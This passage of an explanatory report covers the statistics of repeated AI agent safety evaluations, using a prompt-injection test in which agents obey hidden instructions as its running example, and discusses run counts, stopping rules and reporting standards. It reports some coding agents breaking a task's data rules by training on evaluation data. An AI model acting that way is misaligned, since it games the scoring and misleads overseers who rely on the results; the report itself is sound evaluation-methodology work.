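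Graders set a similar limit, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that this includes the error from graders who favour different systems. Using 141 responses, Messing estimated how adding graders and prompt wordings would affect the standard error for AILuminate, a chat safety benchmark. Using three prompt wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five wordings, three graders and eight repeats of every call would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

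### The limit on repeated runs

For estimating the rate on new scenarios, R trials of one scenario are worth

R/(1 + (R − 1) × ICC)

independent trials, where the denominator is the design effect. Dividing the top and bottom by R gives 1/(1/R + (1 − 1/R) × ICC), which approaches 1/ICC as R grows. With the ICC of 0.553 in the invented data, the limit is 1.81, so the 100 scenarios can never be worth more than 181 independent trials:

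| Runs of the 100 scenarios | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent independent trials | 100 | 129 | 142 | 156 | 167 | 181 |

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 language models on programming problems and found a median limit of 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. They left out two models with inconsistent settings. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. About 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, so repetition had little variation to average out.

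These models each wrote a single answer at temperature 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably raise the limit. The ICCs that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for agents with web search imply limits between 1.3 and 3.3.

Messing also compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that first added new questions and then, when those ran out, new prompt wordings.

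### When repeats are worth their cost

New scenarios aren't free, because someone has to write the attack, build the inbox and check the grader. If a new scenario costs c_s and a trial costs c_t, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs per scenario is

R* = √((W/B) × (c_s/c_t)).

In the invented data, W/B is 0.81. If a scenario costs as much as 100 trials, nine runs per scenario is best. Anything from 3 to 30 runs gives a standard error within about 6% of the best, while a single run gives a standard error 24% larger.

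A few repeats also show how much the agent's results vary, which single runs can't. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough for a useful estimate of the ICC. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* that if an agent always gives the same result on a task, one run per task gives the exact score, but the evaluator can't know that the agent is this consistent.

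Researchers planned five runs of 880 coding tasks but allowed themselves only 1,100 of the 4,400 results. Their design uses one run of every task and a second run of 220 tasks chosen at random. If the two results disagree on few of those 220 tasks, the confidence interval for the score can safely be narrower. In 15 of 16 configurations, the interval was narrower on average than with 1,100 results picked at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The interval is for the score that all 4,400 results would give, so it doesn't account for new tasks.

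For a fixed suite, extra runs are most useful on scenarios whose results vary. The ideal plan, called Neyman allocation, gives each scenario runs in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). In the invented grid, that means about 27 runs for each unreliable scenario, 20 for each dangerous one and none for the other 60. The standard error for these 100 scenarios would fall from 0.75 to 0.47 points. But a real evaluator has to estimate the probabilities from a pilot.

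Pooling pilot and later runs can badly understate the risk if the pilot results determine which scenarios are run again. Suppose an evaluator runs every scenario twice, adds eight runs for those that failed at least once, and then divides failures by runs for each scenario. A scenario with a 20% chance of failure passes both pilot runs 64% of the time and is then recorded as never failing. On average, this method estimates its failure rate as 9.8%, less than half the true value. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) avoids this bias by averaging the pilot and later runs separately and combining the two averages with weights chosen in advance. This requires at least one later run for every scenario.

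Repeated runs are necessary to estimate how often an agent fails at least once, or every time, in k attempts, because an unbiased estimate needs at least k runs of each scenario.

Repeated runs are also essential for understanding scenarios with mixed results. In *ContractBench* (2026), an agent benchmark with time and request limits, 87% of model-task combinations gave the same result every time. Most of the variation came from eight of the 33 tasks, where the agent's decisions about timing were critical. An engineer who wants to know why agents sometimes fail these eight tasks would learn more from rerunning them than from writing new ones.

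### Comparing two agents

Two agents, or two versions of a prompt, should face the same scenarios. If x and y are their failure rates on each scenario, the variance of the average difference is

(s_x² + s_y² − 2 × Cov(x, y))/n,

as Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, explains. The covariance is large if the scenarios that are dangerous for one agent are also dangerous for the other, and it then cancels most of the variation between scenarios.

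Take the earlier example in which a warning about hidden instructions lowers the ASR from 15% to 12.5%. With 1,000 trials of each prompt in one session, the standard errors for new scenarios are:

| Design for each prompt | Old prompt's ASR | Difference between the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios × 10 runs | 2.76 | 1.11 |
| 200 scenarios × 5 runs | 2.02 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 scenarios × 1 run | 1.13 | 1.06 |

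Repeated runs are nearly as good as new scenarios for this comparison, but they would be worse if the warning worked against only some kinds of attack.

If each prompt is run once per scenario, McNemar's test uses only the scenarios where the results differ. Suppose the new prompt fixes 12 failures and introduces 5. If the prompts were equally safe, each of these 17 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, and a split at least this uneven would occur 14% of the time, so the 7-point improvement is weak evidence. With several runs, the evaluator should average each scenario's results before comparing the prompts. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) gives every version of a coding agent the same 136 tasks with the same four seeds, then calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks.

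Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 on five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task disappeared. Jarmak also abandoned a paired design after noticing that one configuration received a modified copy of the code, which meant that tasks with the same name were no longer the same for both configurations.

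Both agents should also run in the same session. If each agent instead has its own five sessions, with τ = 2.1, the difference between their averages has a standard error of at least √(2 × 4.43/5) = 1.3 points. Even with unlimited runs, the chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 3.7 points would then be below 80%.

Medical researchers face this limit when they assign whole hospitals, rather than single patients, to a treatment. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) show in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* that a trial with a fixed number of such clusters can't reliably detect differences below a certain size, however many patients each cluster has. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* reports that a trial with five clusters per treatment can't reach 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation if the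 ICC exceeds 0.079.

Testing both agents in every session removes the part of τ that they share. Alternating between them within a session also helps, because if a server slows down halfway through, it affects both agents.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A power analysis starts from the smallest difference that would change a decision, Δ. A common aim is an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, which requires Δ to be about 2.8 standard errors. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two R-run averages has a variance of 2σ²/R, so each agent needs about

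R = 16σ²/Δ² runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this calculation to their coding benchmark of 500 tasks, using the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they had observed:

| Standard deviation of one run | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

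Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. For a typical agent, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9,000 attempts across both agents. The smallest numbers in the table are enough only if the evaluator already knows σ from other runs. The calculation applies only to these 500 tasks, since σ doesn't include the variation from choosing different tasks.

In the invented example, ten runs of each prompt would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the 2.5-point improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 16 runs per prompt. Comparing rare failure rates takes many more trials. For example, distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 independent trials of each agent.

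Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, show how large these numbers can get when there is only one task. Coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and were scored from 0 to 1 on how accurately the program ranked late flights above punctual ones. Six agent-model pairings ran 52 times each, and every machine ran every pairing.

The standard deviation between runs of one pairing of agent and model was typically 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095 on average. When two pairings with the same model had three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Detecting the largest differences between agents on the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka caution that they chose these differences after seeing the data, which makes the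 required numbers of runs look smaller than they should. Even 113 runs of each agent would only show which one is better at this task.

The experiment also shows why a safety comparison can need more runs than a performance comparison. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. One pairing broke the rules in none of its 52 runs, and another in five of its 52. If their true rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, before accounting for the fact that these pairings had the lowest and highest counts of the six.

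Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, used a method that needs fewer runs. They ran each baseline agent three times, assumed that a modified agent varies as much as its baseline, and set a stricter threshold for modifications they ran only once. They checked the assumption in nine cases and found no clear increase in variation in eight. Because each baseline has only three runs, the method is best for detecting large effects.

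### When to stop

Adding runs until a difference appears is an error because each extra test raises the probability of finding one by chance. Suppose the old and new prompts are equally safe. If the engineer does one planned test with a threshold of 0.05, the probability of a false alarm is 5%. If the engineer instead tests after every run and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, that probability is about 19% over ten runs and approaches 100% as the number of runs grows without limit.

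A developer can make the same error by rerunning a test until the agent looks safe. In the invented data, the true ASR is 15%, but about 15% of single runs have an ASR of 12% or less. A developer who plans to stop at the first such run and report only that one has about an 80% chance of getting it within ten runs.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of runs in advance and report them all. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends group-sequential tests, which medical trials use to allow early stopping. The evaluator decides in advance how many times to look at the results and applies a stricter threshold at each look than a single test would need. With Pocock's version and five looks, the p-value has to be below about 0.016 at a given look to count as significant, which keeps the overall probability of a false alarm at 5%.

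Their method assumes independent observations, so an evaluator can't treat every repeated trial of a scenario as a new one. The observations could be the differences between whole runs if the suite is fixed, but each batch should contain new scenarios if the conclusions are to cover new attacks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that early stopping saves little when two models perform similarly, because the comparison may need almost the full benchmark.

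An evaluator who wants to estimate a rate can instead stop when the interval is narrow enough, regardless of which agent is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool for this from the UK AI Security Institute. By default, the tool ends testing when a 97% Bayesian interval is less than 5 points wide. In nine tests with about 200 questions and ten planned runs, it cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points.

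This rule can stop too early when failures are rare, because intervals near 0% are narrow. With independent trials and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, 68 trials without a failure are enough to satisfy it. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 50% chance of passing all 68.

Pilditch's tool multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%, which requires about five times as many clean trials. It makes no such adjustment near 100%, where a very safe agent would score if safe results counted as 1. A safety evaluator should therefore score a successful attack as 1 and a safe result as 0.

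The intervals can also be too narrow. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The method assumes that the model doesn't drift during the evaluation and that the items come in random order.

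## Reporting standards for repeated evaluations

A reader can check a stopping rule or an error bar only if the evaluator publishes how many runs there were and what happened to each. Medical researchers have the same problem with reviews that combine several trials, and have developed shared reporting standards for them. The best known is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a 27-item checklist whose current version dates from 2020.

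### What medical reviews must report

Reporting standards exist because a combined result depends on choices that readers can't see. Authors who decide which outcomes to report after looking at the data can get a favourable average even if their arithmetic is correct. Companies have also held back bad results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the drug maker Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

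Under PRISMA, authors report how many records they found, excluded and included, usually in a flow diagram. They must describe their statistical model, how they measured heterogeneity and looked for its causes, and how they assessed the risk that some results are missing because nobody published them. They must also say where they registered the review, what they changed afterwards, and whether others can get the data and code.

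PRISMA only covers reporting, so a review that calculates its confidence interval with a poor method still complies if it names the method. Advice on methods comes from Cochrane's handbook and from checklists such as the one Brini and Leung published in 2026. They recommend Hartung–Knapp intervals and ask authors to report I² without treating it as the size of the disagreement. They prefer the prediction interval for interpretation.

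Brini and Leung also want authors to plan a second analysis before seeing the results, one that leaves out the studies most at risk of bias. An evaluator could likewise plan an analysis that leaves out sessions in which many trials crashed.

### The same items for runs

Most of these items have a direct counterpart in a repeated evaluation:

| Medical review | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|
| Protocol registered in advance, and later changes | Planned scenarios, runs, sessions, grader and stopping rule, dated before the first run, and later changes |
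| Records found, excluded and included | Runs started, finished, crashed and excluded, with reasons |
| Outcome and effect measure | Estimand: which rate, for which scenarios and sessions |
| Statistical model and heterogeneity | Unit of analysis, model, τ and prediction interval |
| Risk of bias in each study | Machine settings, share of trials graded, and the grader's error rate |
| Results missing from the synthesis | Runs, graders and configurations left out of the report |
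| Data and code | One line of data per trial, and the grading code |

The failure rate can depend on which runs are counted. Suppose the evaluator in the five-session example started 52 runs and two crashed without producing any results. The 50 finished runs contain 750 failures in 5,000 trials, or 15%. Counting the 200 missing trials as safe gives 14.4%, and counting them as failures gives 18.3%. Readers can't see this uncertainty if the report mentions only the 50 finished runs.

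An error bar needs a stated unit of analysis. If ten runs of the invented grid are reported only as "15% ± 2.2", readers can't tell that the margin comes from naive pooling, which makes it wrong both for rerunning the same scenarios and for generalizing to new ones.

The settings should include the memory and time limits and how strictly the system enforced them, since a memory limit alone moved a coding score by 6 points in Anthropic's experiment. They should also include the date of each session, the endpoint, and the grader's version and instructions.

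Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, argue that releasing results for individual test items should become the default, because nobody can assess what a benchmark measures from total scores. For repeated runs, the released file needs one line per trial, listing the session, run, scenario, result and reason the trial stopped. The five-session example would take 5,000 short lines, or less than a megabyte. Readers could then calculate a different estimand without asking the developer.

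### Publishing only the best run

Publication bias arises when researchers or journals publish favourable results and leave the others in a drawer. A developer who runs a test several times and reports the lowest attack success rate (ASR) produces the same bias. In one session of the invented evaluation, where the true ASR is 15%, the best run would on average show:

| Runs to choose from | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
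|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the best run | 15.0% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 11.3% |

Choosing among ten single-run sessions, with a τ of 2.1 points, would lower the figure to about 10%. A developer can do this without intending to mislead anyone. An engineer who sees 18% may suspect a fault in the set-up, fix something minor and run the test again, but probably would not look for a fault after seeing 12%.

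A developer can also grade the same transcripts with several graders and publish only the most favourable result. This is harder to expose than publishing a lucky run. If a developer publishes a lucky run of 11%, another laboratory that repeats the test will probably get a rate closer to 15%. But if three graders find failure rates of 12%, 15% and 18% and the developer publishes only the 12%, another laboratory that uses the same grader will get about 12% again. The evaluator should therefore choose the grader before seeing the results, preferably by comparing graders with human judgements, and report the rate from every grader tried.

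Medical researchers look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the average, and small ones should scatter evenly to both sides. If almost no small studies fall on one side, unfavourable ones may be missing. Egger's test uses a regression to check for this asymmetry. Brini and Leung stress that both the plot and the test detect only a difference between small and large studies, which can have other causes, such as less careful methods in the small ones.

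Funnel plots and Egger's regression are almost useless for detecting unreported repeated runs. Cochrane's handbook advises against testing for asymmetry with fewer than about ten studies, or when the studies are of similar size. Five sessions with the same standard error lie on one horizontal line in a funnel plot, so Egger's regression, which relies on differences in precision, cannot detect asymmetry. If a developer hides seven of ten runs, the missing runs are the same size as the published ones, so the plot shows no gap among the small runs.

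A funnel plot of attack success rates (ASRs) can look lopsided even when it covers many sessions of different sizes and none are missing, because sessions with low rates have smaller standard errors.

A record made before the results exist protects much better against omitted runs. If the plan specifies five sessions of ten runs, and every run gets a number when it starts, a missing run leaves a gap in the numbering. An outside body would have to hold the plan or the log, because a developer could otherwise renumber the runs.

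### What AI standards bodies ask for

NIST announced its draft guidance AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary and cover agents as well as language models. NIST took comments until 31 March and appears not to have published a final version by early December.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives a detailed account of what the draft contains. It asks evaluators to analyse uncertainty, consider publishing results for single items, and qualify their claims. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft names two sources of random variation, the model's sampling and the choice of test items. It has no separate term for sessions, although it warns that the prompt format and the conditions of the task environment can add variation that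 the analysis doesn't capture. (A companion report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistical models.)

The draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They ran each task five times in a study of 14 models and argue that accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks. They also want reports to include each task's variance across runs and a warning that a single run doesn't establish that an agent can do a task reliably.

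A single run can't show run-to-run variation, but requiring five runs for every evaluation would sometimes waste money. When the question is the average attack success rate (ASR) on new scenarios, adding scenarios is usually a better use of the same number of trials. A standard could instead require evaluators to state the quantity they are estimating and explain why their number of runs suits it.

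The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It builds on the NIST draft and recommends that evaluators record each change to their protocol, the reason for it and its effect on the results. These records would show whether an engineer fixed the set-up only after bad runs. The guidance also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample.

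But the guidance excludes agent evaluations, adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Those exclusions cover nearly everything in a repeated agent safety test, although many of the guidance's practices apply to agents too, according to the document. The guidance also cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility.

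McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM checklist for chemical and biological tests in the model reports that developers publish with a release. Developers who follow it report the exact model version, an uncertainty measure, the number of runs, and whether anyone compared the automatic grader with people or other graders. They also report what result would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance. These items would also suit a hijacking test, but a version for agents would need further items on sessions and crashed trials.

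### Princeton's reliability scores

The Princeton researchers also publish reliability scores that others could report. Princeton University's *Methodology* defines overall reliability as the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1. Consistency measures whether repeated runs give similar outcomes, take similar actions and use similar resources. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Robustness measures how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.

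The outcome part of consistency is closest to the subject here. For a task with K runs, success rate p and sample variance s², it is

1 − s²/(p(1 − p)),

with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and any negative value raised to 0. But for results of 0 and 1, s² equals p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), so the fraction is above 1 whenever the runs disagree at all. A task with one failure in ten runs therefore scores 0, the same as a task with five. The average over tasks is simply the share of tasks on which all runs agree.

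That share falls as the number of runs grows. For the invented agent, it would be about 89% with two runs, 76% with five, 67% with ten and 60% with a hundred. Published scores should include K, and only agents with the same K should be compared.

Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure may also explain part of the result, since an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent. The paper also reports that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily.

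The safety score is separate from overall reliability:

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

A language model finds violations in the transcripts and rates their severity as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Scoring safety separately from consistency makes sense, since an agent that leaks the same password every time is consistent but unsafe. But an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%, because the weighted frequency is 0.01 in both cases. When agents can take irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, evaluators should report how often violations of each severity occur.

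### What developers and researchers disclose

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of a few basic settings needed to repeat the test, and 94% lacked the temperature. For agent benchmarks, the evaluation plan and its limits were always missing, and no benchmark record linked to a preregistered plan.

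For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 17% of them on average.

These figures describe public databases, so they may miss details that a developer published in a long report. However, the basic settings don't include the seed or the hardware, so even a complete record could have too little detail for a repeated evaluation.

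Reuel and colleagues also found that only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 52% of cases. This threshold is not adjusted for sampling error. Two single runs of the invented agent would differ by more than 5 points about 10% of the time if they were done in one session, and about 22% of the time if they were done in two sessions with a τ of 2.1 points. Chance therefore probably explains some of these disagreements.

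Some safety reports, such as Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 and *SkillSafetyBench*, print enough counts for readers to estimate how much repeated results vary. But few reports compare sessions, so readers can rarely estimate τ. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists missing statistical tests among the common flaws of agent benchmarks, along with incomplete grading programs and test software that agents can exploit.

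### One result, two reports

A typical report of the five-session example would be:

> ASR: 15%.

This could be the average of 50 runs, or the best of ten runs by an agent that fails about 19% of the time. A complete version takes 76 words:

> The agent obeyed hidden instructions in 15% of single attempts. The 95% prediction interval for the rate in a new session with these scenarios is 8.5–21.5%, and the 95% Hartung–Knapp interval for the average rate over such sessions is 12.2–17.8%. The estimated standard deviation between sessions (τ) is 2.1 percentage points. Five sessions each contained ten finished runs of the same 100 scenarios. Two more runs crashed; the overall rate would be 14.4% if all their trials were counted as safe and 18.3% if all were counted as failures. A program graded every finished trial by inspecting the mailbox. The plan, settings and trial data are public.

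A regulator with a 20% limit would probably approve the agent after reading the first version but ask for more sessions after reading the second. The complete version omits I² because readers can calculate it from the trial data, and because many would mistake an I² of 89% for the size of the disagreement.

### Cost, secrecy and empty checklists

Those 76 words take little time to write, but the 50 runs they describe may be expensive. The International Network advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. An evaluator who can afford only one run can report it honestly by writing "one run, one session, variation between sessions unknown".

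Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold details. A published attack may help real attackers, and future models may train on it, which would make the test easier for those models. But a line recording that scenario 94 failed in run 7 of session 3 reveals nothing about the attack, so a developer can publish the trial data with code numbers in place of the texts, though readers then can't judge whether the scenarios resemble real attacks. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the model report. The same body could confirm how many runs the developer started.

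Reuel and colleagues note that manual checklists duplicate work and that evaluators have seldom adopted them. Their system fills in records automatically from existing databases and shows which fields are empty, without giving grades. They acknowledge that a completeness score doesn't measure rigour. A report with "15% ± 2.2, ten runs" would satisfy STREAM's question about uncertainty and the number of runs, even though the interval is less than half as wide as it should be for new scenarios.

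Brini and Leung write that authors filling in the PRISMA checklist for literature searches may mark a skipped step "Not Applicable" when they should say in the article that they didn't do it. An evaluator who kept no record of crashed trials should likewise write "not recorded" instead of leaving the field blank, since readers may take a blank for zero.

A standard is harder to satisfy by rote if a program calculates the reported numbers from the trial data. The evaluator would upload a file of the trial data, and the program would count the runs and crashes and calculate the rates and intervals for the chosen estimand. A wrong entry in the report would not match the file. The program couldn't detect a run that the evaluator never uploaded, so someone outside the developer would still have to compare the file with the plan.
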